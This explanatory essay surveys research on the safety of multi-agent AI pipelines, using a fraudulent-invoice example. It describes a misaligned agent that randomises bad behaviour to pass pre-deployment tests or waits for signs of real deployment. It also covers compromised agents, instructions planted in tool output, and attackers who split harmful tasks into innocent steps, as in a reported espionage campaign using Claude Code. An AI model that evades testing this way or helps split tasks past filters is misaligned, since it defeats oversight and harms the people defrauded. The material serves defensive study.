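A misaligned agent gains $R$ if it behaves badly once deployed, loses 1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. Suppose the principal deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. Its expected payoff is

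$$p^N\bigl[R-(R+1)\,p\bigr],\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad p=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

The AI randomises between behaving well and behaving badly, because always behaving badly would prevent its deployment and always behaving well would get it deployed to do what it dislikes. Running more tests therefore makes it more likely to be exposed.

| Number of tests | Chance of passing all if $R=1$ | Chance of passing all if $R=9$ |
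|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 0.2% |

Separate random choices help the misaligned agent here, although they hurt the filters in the three-kinds game. An agent that always gave the same answer to the same input would have to behave well everywhere or badly everywhere. It would prefer to behave badly, so a single test would catch it.

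The tests can also improve the agent's behaviour after deployment. If $R$ is 9, the agent will accept deployment as long as it doesn't have to behave well more than 90% of the time. A principal who commits to deploying any agent that behaves well in slightly under 90% of a long series of tests can get it to behave well almost that often. If good behaviour helps the principal as much as bad behaviour harms it, even the misaligned agent is then worth deploying. Without commitment, the principal loses this benefit but can still screen out misaligned agents.

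Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers everything but doesn't know how many tests there will be. Randomizing the number of tests works about as well if the principal can commit to it. Without commitment, it achieves nothing, because a misaligned agent that reaches the last possible episode knows that the task is real and will behave badly. The principal would therefore deploy at that point only if it was willing to deploy the agent untested.

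Screening still works when the agent gets clues about whether it is in a test, as long as the principal can commit and every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The second condition is hard to meet for an acting model that pays invoices. If a confirmation from the real bank never appears in tests, the model can wait for one before it misbehaves.

The company also has to be able to simulate the task, judge the agent's behaviour correctly and make sure that the agent cares only about what happens in the real task. Paying an invoice comes close to meeting these conditions, since a company can send fake invoices to a fake bank and knows the right account numbers. Chen and colleagues doubt that the conditions hold for long projects whose results are hard to judge. They also leave out what happens after an agent fails. An agent that expects the company to deploy a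 successor with similar goals has less reason to behave well. But they assume an extreme form of misalignment, in which the agent would rather not be deployed than behave well. If the agent would rather behave well than not be deployed, the company can get it to behave well every time.

### Designing a team that survives a compromised member

A company can also change who sees what and whose approval an action needs. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) automates these choices by modelling them as a Stackelberg game. A designer commits to a system of agents, tools and communication links. An adversary then picks a fixed number of agents, usually one, and overwrites their instructions. The designer maximises the quality of the system's normal work plus its safety under the adversary's best attack. In the invoice pipeline, the adversary might take over the reading model completely, which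 is a stronger attack than planting a sentence in an email.

Both players are language models, with GPT-5.1 as the designer and Qwen3-32B as the attacker. In each of 25 rounds, the designer makes one change to an earlier design, such as adding an agent or rewriting its instructions. The attacker then tries 25 attacks on the result, and the designer receives the five most damaging ones with a report on the quality of the system's work. The agents inside the system run on Llama 3.3. Judge models score safety and quality from 1 to 5, and their scores agreed well with human ratings of 50 runs.

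The tests of MaMa used six environments, four from the BAD-ACTS benchmark and two from the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows safety scores for the BAD-ACTS environments, averaged over the five least safe of 25 runs. The starting designs already limited each agent's access to tools.

| Environment | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | MaMa design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
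| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The quality of normal work stayed about the same or improved, and was close to that of systems designed for quality alone. In the best designs, a harmful action often needed one agent to request it, another to draft it and a third to approve it, so a single compromised agent could do little without deceiving the others.

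MaMa's designs also resisted attacks that weren't used during the search. In one test, the adversary had to make a specific agent take a specific harmful action, and fixed rules determined whether it succeeded. The comparison includes Guardian Agents, an earlier defence in which separate agents intercept messages and stop the run if they find a malicious action.

| Targeted attacks that succeed | Starting defences | Guardian Agents | MaMa |
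|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 47% | 45% | 25% |

MaMa's results were more mixed when the attacker instead planted instructions in the output of tools, which is closer to the invoice attack. In travel planning, the attack's success rate fell from 10% with Guardian Agents to under 1% with MaMa, but for the personal assistant it fell only from 30% to 24%. In code generation, the attack succeeded 10% of the time against MaMa, slightly more than the 8% against a simple defence that marks tool output as data.

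Most designs stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, even though the search had used only one. Designing against three from the start lowered the quality of the work, and the personal assistant's score fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Nöther and colleagues conclude that designing against more adversaries makes systems safer, but safety scores rose steadily only in travel planning, and in code generation they fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

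The Stackelberg formulation assumes that the adversary finds the best possible attack. If it does, the safety score is a guaranteed minimum against any attacker with the same powers. A language model that tries 25 attacks can't provide this guarantee, because it may miss a more damaging one. The designer's search isn't guaranteed to find the best design either.

In MaMa's travel-planning tests, the safety score was 4.84 with Mistral 7B as the attacker and 2.2 with Gemma 3. A company that tested only with Mistral would have judged the system almost perfectly safe. The scores are therefore best read as the damage one particular attacker managed to do, and a company should repeat the test whenever a stronger attacking model becomes available.

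## What happens when components or their owners want different things?

The filters in the previous section had the same goal and lacked only each other's information. In many pipelines, though, one company supplies the invoices, another the model that summarises them, and a third the software that pays them. Each company can gain by shaping what the next stage learns, or by leaving the safety work to someone else.

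### Choosing what the next stage learns

Suppose a billing platform submits a batch of disputed invoices, only 30% of which are safe. The platform knows which ones are safe and earns a fee for every invoice the company accepts. The acting model accepts any invoice that is at least 50% likely to be safe, a far lower threshold than in the running example. Without more information, the model would reject the whole batch.

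If the platform labelled every invoice honestly, the company would accept 30% of them. The platform can raise this to 60% by labelling all the safe invoices "verified", along with three in seven of the harmful ones. The company knows this rule and reasons correctly from it, but each invoice it accepts is still only 50% likely to be safe.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In the standard model, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender commits to a rule for sending signals, and the receiver knows the rule. Suppose signal $k$ occurs with probability $\alpha_k$ and leads the receiver to believe that an item is safe with probability $q_k$. These beliefs must average out to the true share of safe items, $p$. If $v(q)$ is the sender's payoff when the receiver's belief is $q$, the best the sender can do is

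$$V(p)=\max \sum_k \alpha_k\, v(q_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k q_k = p.$$

Here $v$ is 1 for beliefs of at least 50% and 0 below that. The platform's rule produces a belief of 50% for six invoices in ten and 0 for the other four. These beliefs average 30% and give $V=0.6$.

### A mediator that can withhold but not invent

Suppose the platform's labels reach the company only through a reading model that another vendor supplies. This mediator can drop or blur a label, but it has no evidence of its own to add. An earlier section treated dropped and blurred labels as accidents, but here the vendor chooses which labels to drop or blur. The vendor's contract gives it a gain of 1 for each safe invoice the company accepts and a loss of 2 for each harmful one, so it breaks even when two-thirds of the accepted invoices are safe.

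Under the platform's old rule, the vendor would lose money on the labelled invoices and drop the label, and the company would then reject everything. The platform therefore has to label fewer harmful invoices, until two-thirds of the labelled ones are safe. The label can then cover 0.30/(2/3), or 45%, of the batch. The last column of the table assumes that the company gains 1 from a safe invoice and loses 1 from a harmful one, as a 50% bar implies.

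| What reaches the company | Accepted | Harmful share of accepted | Company's gain per 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 0 |
| The truth | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| The platform's best rule | 60% | 1/2 | 0 |
| The best rule with the mediator | 45% | 1/3 | 15 |

The mediator halves the number of harmful invoices accepted because it is stricter than the company. If it lost 1 or less per harmful invoice, it would pass on the original labels. Even if it received honest labels, a mediator that earned a fee per accepted invoice would blend harmful invoices with the safe ones until acceptance was back at 60%.

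Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, solve the general problem. The sender chooses its rule first. Each mediator then sees the rules chosen before its own and picks one, and the receiver knows all of them. With one mediator, the sender solves the same problem as before under an extra constraint. If $m(q)$ is the mediator's payoff, any two beliefs $q_1$ and $q_2$ that the sender uses must satisfy

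$$\lambda\, m(q_1)+(1-\lambda)\,m(q_2)\ \ge\ m\bigl(\lambda q_1+(1-\lambda)q_2\bigr)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The left side is what the mediator gets by passing both signals on, and the right side is what it gets by merging them. The beliefs 0 and 50% fail this test in the example, while 0 and two-thirds pass.

A single mediator never helps the sender, because it adds a constraint, which cannot raise the sender's maximum payoff. In the sender's best equilibrium, the mediator passes everything on, because the sender has already removed whatever the mediator would have withheld. The reading model's log would therefore show that the model had withheld nothing. If an engineer concluded that the model was redundant and removed it, acceptance would rise back to 60%.

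A second mediator can help the sender by changing what the first one gains from blurring the sender's signals. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, an item is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the sender does best if the receiver learns the true state. Without a second mediator, the first would blur the signals so that the receiver assigns state 1 a probability of either 25% or 100%. The second mediator gets nothing when that probability is 25%, so it would blur such a report further, eliminating the first mediator's gain. The first mediator therefore passes on the truth, the second does the same, and the sender gets its ideal outcome.

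For any number of mediators $n$, the solution works backwards from the end of the chain. Let $\mathcal M_{n+1}$ contain every possible distribution of beliefs, and let $m_i$ be mediator $i$'s payoff. Then

$$\mathcal M_i=\bigl\{\mu\in\mathcal M_{i+1}:\ \mathbb E_\mu[m_i]\ge \mathbb E_\nu[m_i]\ \text{for every blurring } \nu \text{ of } \mu \text{ in } \mathcal M_{i+1}\bigr\}.$$

A distribution is in $\mathcal M_i$ if no later mediator would blur it and mediator $i$ can't gain from any blurring that the later ones would leave unchanged. The sender picks its best distribution in $\mathcal M_1$. With two mediators, this may require three signals even though an item has only two possible states. In some cases, a sender with only two signals can't secure any fixed fraction of the best payoff, so an interface that allows only "pass" and "flag" can greatly reduce the sender's payoff.

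These theorems assume that payoffs change smoothly with the receiver's belief, but payoffs can jump when the receiver switches between accepting and rejecting. Arieli and colleagues prove versions that allow jumps, using equilibria in which players come arbitrarily close to their best payoffs. In the example, the platform would make slightly more than two-thirds of the labelled invoices safe, to give the vendor a positive reason to pass them on.

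Bypassing a mediator can help or hurt the company. Arieli and colleagues cite a result that, in networks with two-way communication, a sender connected to the receiver by two separate routes can achieve whatever it could by direct persuasion. This helps the company if the sender is honest and the mediator is hiding something, but in the billing example it would bring back the 60%.

### When nobody can commit

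The platform's rule works only if the platform can't depart from it. This is plausible if the rule is code that the company can test, but a language model that writes a new message for each invoice may not follow a fixed rule.

Without commitment, the platform will give every invoice whichever label leads to the most acceptances. The label then carries no information, so a labelled invoice is still only 30% likely to be safe, and the company accepts none. The platform loses its whole 60%, and a mediator can't help because it receives no information to pass on.

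Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In hierarchical cheap talk, these messages pass through a chain of self-interested parties. Some information can survive if the parties' interests partly overlap. But if everyone follows a fixed rule without randomising, mediators can't get more information through than direct communication would. Each of the sender's messages then leads to one definite action by the receiver, so the sender is in effect choosing among actions. It could make the same choices by speaking to the receiver directly, and the receiver would have the same reasons to take those actions.

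This argument fails if randomising is allowed. Suppose an invoice is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the company immediately releases a share of the payment equal to the probability that the invoice is safe. The platform wants the share to be 60 percentage points higher than the company would release if it knew the truth. It therefore wants only 60% released for a harmful invoice, perhaps because releasing the full amount would attract an audit, and as much as possible for a safe one.

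If the platform talks to the company directly, it won't report honestly. If the company believed the platform's reports, it would release 0% for an invoice reported as harmful and 100% for one reported as safe. For a harmful invoice, 0% is 60 points lower than the platform wants, while 100% is only 40 points higher. The platform therefore calls every invoice safe, so the company learns nothing from the reports and releases 50%.

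Now suppose the reading model turns a quarter of the "safe" reports into "harmful" ones. An invoice that arrives as "harmful" then has a 20% chance of being safe, so the company releases 20%. This is 40 points below what the platform wants. Lying would put it 40 points above, which is no better, so the platform is willing to tell the truth. The company's average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the reading model discards good information.

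The vendor will randomise like this only if it doesn't care which report it sends about a safe invoice. It won't care if it wants the company to release 60% for a safe invoice, so a vendor that is more cautious than the company can offset a platform that is too eager. The arrangement is fragile because both the platform and the vendor must be exactly indifferent, and because cheap talk always has another equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

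### When a better-informed adviser does harm

The receiver in these examples never loses by getting more information, but it can lose when an attacker knows the information is coming. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI adviser that shares the defender's goal and knows something that neither the defender nor the attacker does. The adviser can't commit in advance to staying silent.

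In the simplest case, advice is useless if the attacker hears it too. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each expects 1/2 of the treasure. The defender's expected share rises to 3/4 if only the defender learns where the treasure is, but stays at 1/2 if both learn. Selective advice can sometimes help even when the attacker hears it. In another game, the adviser reveals the facts only the defender can use and stays vague about those only the attacker can use. This raises the defender's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while revealing everything leaves it at 1/2.

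Those games are zero-sum. When the two sides' interests aren't directly opposed, even private advice can leave the defender worse off. In a pipeline version of one of the paper's games, the defender either pays one of two accounts, each equally likely to be the right one, or holds the payment. At the same time, the attacker chooses between two attacks, L and R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

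| Defender's action | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the right account | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Hold the payment | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Pay the wrong account | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, guessing which account is right is too risky, so the defender holds the payment. The attacker's best reply is R, and the defender gets 3. If the adviser privately tells the defender which account is right, the defender does better by paying it than by holding the payment, whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, so the defender gets 2. Ignoring the advice wouldn't help, because the defender would get only 1 against L.

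Public advice can do more damage. Suppose a company's filters are equally likely to be strong or weak, and an adviser can publish proof of which they are.

| Filters | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker doesn't know whether the filters are strong and chooses the minor attack, which gives the company 2. With the adviser, the attacker can learn this. When the filters are strong, the adviser publishes the proof, because this deters the attack and gives the company 3. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the filters are weak, and launches a major attack that gives the company −10. The company gets −3.5 on average with the adviser, compared with 2 without it.

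In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if the adviser could commit to saying nothing useful. Once the adviser knows the facts, a promise of silence isn't credible, because speaking would help the defender in that case. A company could make silence credible by not giving the adviser access to the facts. The payoffs were chosen to produce the loss, so the results prove that such games exist but don't show how often a real adviser would do harm.

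The paper's main theorem assumes that the AI's advice is public because the AI can't tell who is asking. In almost every zero-sum game, someone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with comparatively little computation. So if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, advice that always gives the defender its best strategy also gives the attacker the attacker's best strategy. Vetting users, or encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it, avoids the problem.

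### Owners who share the work of safety

Differences in what owners want affect both what they report and how much work they put into safety. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both decide how much to invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either or both.

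In the paper's first version, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) posted under the same title, the analysis starts with safety alone. With costs and revenue set to 1 and an equal split, the game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The developer builds the model to safety level $\beta_0$, at a cost of $\beta_0^2$.
3. The specialist raises the level to $\beta_1$, at a cost of $(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$.
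4. The product earns $\beta_1$, because customers pay more for a safer one, and each party gets half.

Either party can walk away, in which case both get nothing. If neither does, their profits are

$$U_G=\tfrac12\beta_1-\beta_0^2,\qquad U_D=\tfrac12\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2,$$

where $G$ is the developer and $D$ the specialist. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives, since beyond that another unit of safety costs it more than its half of the revenue. The developer invests 0.25 for the same reason, and the product reaches 0.5.

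| Floors | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor of 0.4 on the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product would exceed 0.4 without the rule. The floor guarantees the developer a product at level 0.4 even if the developer does nothing. By doing nothing, the developer saves its whole investment and gives up only a little revenue. The specialist then has to add 0.40 instead of 0.25.

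In Varian's free-riding model, described earlier, one party relies on effort the other would make anyway. Here the rule itself makes free-riding attractive by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to requiring only restaurants to inspect ingredients, which gives their suppliers a reason to relax their own checks.

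The effect depends on how strict the rule is. In this example, floors of up to 0.375 change nothing, and floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Higher floors make the product safer, but the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, so the specialist makes no profit. The range that backfires widens as the developer's share of revenue grows. It runs from 0.45 to 0.5 at a 20% share and from about 0.30 to 0.5 at 80%.

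Floors on both parties can benefit everyone. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both profits rise by a third. The floors help because they commit both parties. With only a promise, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75 once the developer had invested 0.5, which would raise its own profit from 0.25 to 0.31 and cut the developer's to 0.13. The developer would foresee this and invest less from the start.

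The published version adds performance and proves that backfiring is common within the model. Let $a$ and $b$ set a party's costs of investing in performance and safety, $c$ the extra cost of investing in both at once, and $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$ the revenue from a unit of each. If

$$c<\min\left(\sqrt{ab},\ \frac{a\,r_\beta}{r_\alpha},\ \frac{b\,r_\alpha}{r_\beta}\right)$$

for both parties, each invests in performance and safety even without regulation. Some floor on the specialist alone, just below the level the product would otherwise reach, then makes the product less safe. If the condition also holds with $|c|$ in place of $c$, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels raises both profits as well as safety. A floor on the developer alone never backfires. Nor does any floor if the market gives neither party a reason to invest in safety, because there is then no investment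 to lose.

Backfiring is common, but it reduced safety only modestly when Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the parties could also bargain over how to split the revenue. It occurred for a narrow set of floors, and a wider range of floors benefited both parties.

They present their theorems as proof that these effects can occur, not as measurements of any law's effects or advice on which legal instrument to use. Their real-world parallels come from older disputes. In the 1990s, US courts held the online service Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. This gave providers a reason to moderate less, but it doesn't test the model because the reason was liability for their own effort, not a minimum requirement imposed on someone else.

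The main results also cover only one developer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between developers could reduce backfiring, because specialists would prefer a model already made safe. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both general-purpose developers and the companies that build on their models, so the result for a rule on specialists alone doesn't apply to it directly. In the model, the effect of these duties depends on how demanding each one is compared with what the parties would do anyway.

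The most important assumption for pipelines is that safety adds up, so a specialist can make up for any shortfall by spending enough. Laufer notes in the Fast Company article that a downstream company can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If the specialist formally meets its safety floor but leaves those weaknesses in place, a developer that cuts back on safety does more damage than the model predicts. The same could happen to a company that buys its two filters from different vendors and sets a minimum catch rate only for the whole pipeline. Setting a minimum in each vendor's contract, and testing it on the items that vendor's filter receives, would make it harder for the input filter's vendor to leave the work to the other.

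## If every component is safe on its own, is the pipeline safe?

A pipeline can do harm even if every component passes its own safety test, because a harmful result may need a combination of two abilities that no single component has. Spera (2026) proves a theorem to this effect in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

### The theorem and its smallest example

Spera describes a system by its capabilities and a list of rules. A rule $(S,T)$ makes the capabilities in $T$ available once all those in $S$ are present. The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains everything the rules can eventually produce from $A$. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, then $A$ is safe when its closure contains nothing in $F$. The theorem states that there are sets $A$ and $B$ with

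$$\mathrm{cl}(A)\cap F=\emptyset,\qquad \mathrm{cl}(B)\cap F=\emptyset,\qquad \mathrm{cl}(A\cup B)\cap F\neq\emptyset.$$

The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule. In the invoice pipeline, let $u_1$ be the ability to change the bank details on a supplier's record, $u_2$ the ability to pay suppliers, and $f$ the ability to pay a thief. The rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. An agent with only $u_1$ can't move money, and one with only $u_2$ can't choose where it goes, but together the two agents can pay the thief.

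This failure can occur only if some rule requires at least two capabilities to unlock another. If a single capability were always enough, then for any capability the two agents could reach together, at least one agent could reach it alone.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It is also close to older results, since security researchers, as Spera acknowledges, have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into dangerous ones. To see how often capabilities depend on one another, Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several others together. But these are ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often a combination is dangerous.

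Spera also claims that better component design can't fix the problem, but this is too strong. Suppose the paying agent refuses to pay any account that changed in the past month until someone has phoned the supplier. Then the two capabilities together no longer produce the forbidden payment. The difficulty is that testing each agent alone may not reveal that this refusal is needed.

Once the company knows the rules, it can check the assembled system in time proportional to the size of the rule list. It pools all the components' capabilities, computes the closure and looks for anything forbidden.

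Some of the paper's other results are wrong. The closure algorithm can quickly decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe combination, by testing the set and then retesting it with each member removed. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. In the three-capability example, adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to $u_1$ gains two. This contradicts another of Spera's theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing gains. Neither error affects the main theorem.

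### Why no single filter can catch a split task

If a sender splits a harmful task into ordinary steps that honest tasks also contain, each filter sees only one step and can't tell the harmful task from an honest one. In game-theoretic terms, the two tasks are in the same information set.

Suppose one task in a hundred is harmful, and harmful tasks always change a supplier's bank details and then request an urgent payment. Among honest tasks, 30% include a change of details, 30% include an urgent payment, and 2% include both. One filter detects only the change and the other detects only the payment, both without error.

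| What a filter sees | Harmful tasks per 10,000 | Honest tasks per 10,000 | Chance of harm | Cost of blocking them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of details | 100 | 2,970 | 3.3% | 2,970 |
| An urgent payment | 100 | 2,970 | 3.3% | 2,970 |
| Both steps | 100 | 198 | 34% | 198 |

With the running example's losses, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 4.8%. Both filters should therefore pass everything, which gives a loss of 2,000, the same as having no filters. No threshold at either stage gives a lower loss. A filter with access to both steps could stop every harmful task, with a loss of 198.

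More accurate filters wouldn't help with split tasks, because each filter already classifies its own step perfectly. The problem is therefore different from evidence that weakens along the chain or filters that miss the same things. A record that stays with the task does help, like the "watchman" that La Malfa and colleagues propose.

Attackers already split tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. The group broke the attacks into small, innocent-looking technical tasks and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers spread the work over many requests to one model rather than over several components, but anyone judging those requests one at a time would have had the same problem as the filters.

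### Does the arrangement matter more than the components?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader claim than Spera. They argue that safety depends mainly on interaction topology (who sees whose output, in what order, and who decides) and less on the models' alignment and size. They also found that large models in a sequence almost never correct the first one's errors, as an earlier section noted.

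The evidence comes from 5,760 artificial credit applications. In each run, one language model plays four roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. In the sequential version, each role reads the application and all the earlier opinions, and the last role decides. The table shows how much the approval rate depends on the order of the roles.

| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
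|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Denials also rose by 23% when an early role used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of neutral wording.

These results show that order can matter a great deal when the components stay the same. They can't show that it matters more than alignment, because Bajaj and colleagues never varied alignment. They did vary model size, which had a large effect. The gap between the highest and lowest approval rates fell from 59 percentage points in the small model to about 21 in the large ones, although the paper says the ordering effect strengthens with scale.

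Model size also mattered when the four roles worked separately and a judge combined their opinions. The small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, so its decisions were almost useless to a lender. The 70-billion-parameter Llama approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Using the larger model largely fixed a failure that the paper attributes to topology.

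The evidence on cascades is also weaker than it looks. With the large models, the four roles agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% with the small one. But all four roles ran on the same model and read the same application, so some of this agreement would have occurred without copying. A fair test would compare this agreement rate with the rate when the roles work separately.

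The paper also gives inconsistent ranges for the models with about 70 billion parameters, 14 points in the main text and more than 21 in the appendix. And a credit decision that depends on which component speaks first is a different kind of fault from a payment to a thief. The study supports testing a pipeline in the order in which it will run and retesting it when that order changes, but not putting less effort into the components.

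### When the reviewer fails and the action is still blocked

A pipeline can also be safer than its components. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents. A supervisor passes on each task, a researcher retrieves documents, a validator approves or refuses, and an executor acts on a database of 1,000 email records. The supervisor follows fixed rules, while the researcher and validator run on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Of the 60 test tasks, 24 were unsafe.

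The executor has two safeguards. It requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use, and it checks the proposed action against a separate policy. In the harsher attack, the researchers replaced the validator in every trial with a routine that forged approvals and held the signing key. Every unsafe action went ahead when the executor ran without the safeguards, and none did when it ran with both.

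Safin and colleagues tested each safeguard alone, in a single run of the 60 tasks, to find out which one was responsible. The token alone was no better than no protection, because an attacker with the key can sign anything. The policy alone did as well as both safeguards together. Tokens may still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the researchers didn't test this.

The first version of the policy got a perfect score, but it copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the trials, so the score shows only that the executor followed its policy. The researchers then wrote a second version without using the labels. It listed the resources that each action could touch, and it also stopped every unsafe action. However, the same group wrote the policy and the tasks, and a policy for a real company would have to cover many more than the 13 types of action in the test.

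In a milder attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery also led it to refuse 49.1% of the legitimate ones (the average of three runs, with a 95% interval of 28% to 70%). The researchers then added an "Observer", a model call that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the text. Wrongful refusals fell to 7.4%. The validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so the Observer might do worse against subtler ones.

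The policy kept working because its inputs did not include the attacker's text. But they included only the proposed action and the resources involved, so if the policy allows changes to bank details and payments to suppliers, it will allow one after the other. Stopping the split fraud would require a policy that also checks what has already happened to the account.

### Contracts between stages

A component's contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees refunds will stay within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. In a chain, the guarantees of earlier stages have to justify the assumptions of later ones.

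Separate guarantees protect the whole system only if together they rule out the harm. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this a formal requirement. If component $i$ has the obligation $\varphi_i$ and the shared safety goal is $\Phi$, then

$$\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\ \Rightarrow\ \Phi.$$

The pipeline in Spera's example can fail this test even if both agents keep their promises. The first agent might promise to change bank details only on request, and the second to pay only accounts on record, but the thief can request a change and get paid. If the second agent instead promises to pay only accounts that the supplier has confirmed by phone, the pipeline passes, provided the confirmation is genuine.

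*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies contracts to the software around an agent. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter then translates that name into an account number. If the adapter substitutes a thief's account and signs the result, the next stage can verify who signed it but not whether the account belongs to merchant 9. The paper therefore requires a trusted directory to confirm the translation separately.

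They prove that every action that takes effect has a valid trail of authorisation, even if the model that proposed it is hostile. This holds under seven conditions:

- an authorised party started the chain
- earlier guarantees justify each stage's assumptions
- each stage leaves security-relevant fields unchanged or gives independently checked evidence for the change
- no stage gains authority, or treats untrusted data as trusted, without a separate grant
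- the final permit covers the exact action
- a last check confirms that the permit is current and unused
- every route to the action goes through that check.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can forge the signatures or corrupt the trusted parts, which include the directory.

In 2,560 simulated attacks, the full system allowed no harmful actions, while the best partial version allowed them in 65.6% of cases. The full system also completed all 700 ordinary tasks. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, designed both the faults and the checks, and the test involved no language model. The results therefore show that the code enforces its rules, but they don't measure how well it would resist real attackers. A bad task split into steps could also pass if an authorised user approved every step, because the system doesn't judge whether the overall task is a good idea.

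### Proofs before each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove mathematically that each tool call will keep the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy and doesn't require trusting the agent.

In their example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of €2,000. It can divide the money as it likes, but a booking that would take the total over €2,000 can't run, because no valid proof exists. The contract applies to a running record of the whole task, so it can rule out combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time. A clause against paying a recently changed account would stop the split fraud, but someone has to think to include it.

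The paper proves that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is hostile. Turning this into safety in the real world takes further assumptions. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $s$ the Airlock's record and $C(s)$ the contract, and let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that the record describes the world correctly. The contract is adequate if

$$\rho(w,s)\wedge C(s)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Safe}(w).$$

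The record must also stay correct while the tools run, a condition the paper calls fidelity. A payment service that charges an unrecorded fee would violate fidelity. The agent must be isolated, with no way to act except through the Airlock. The proof checker must be sound, and the tool descriptions must cover everything the tools might do.

Some contract clauses require judgement that a formula can't supply. The travel contract requires hotels rated at least 7, so the parties agree on a model and a prompt in advance and treat the model's rating as the truth. If an invoice contract relied on a filter's verdict in the same way, the filter's miss rate would apply again, even if the proofs were sound.

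Ciliberto and colleagues also show how to combine modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, without repeating all the proofs. This requires that running one module not change the other in ways the other's proof didn't allow for. The construction covers only one agent under one contract, so it isn't enough for a pipeline with several owners.

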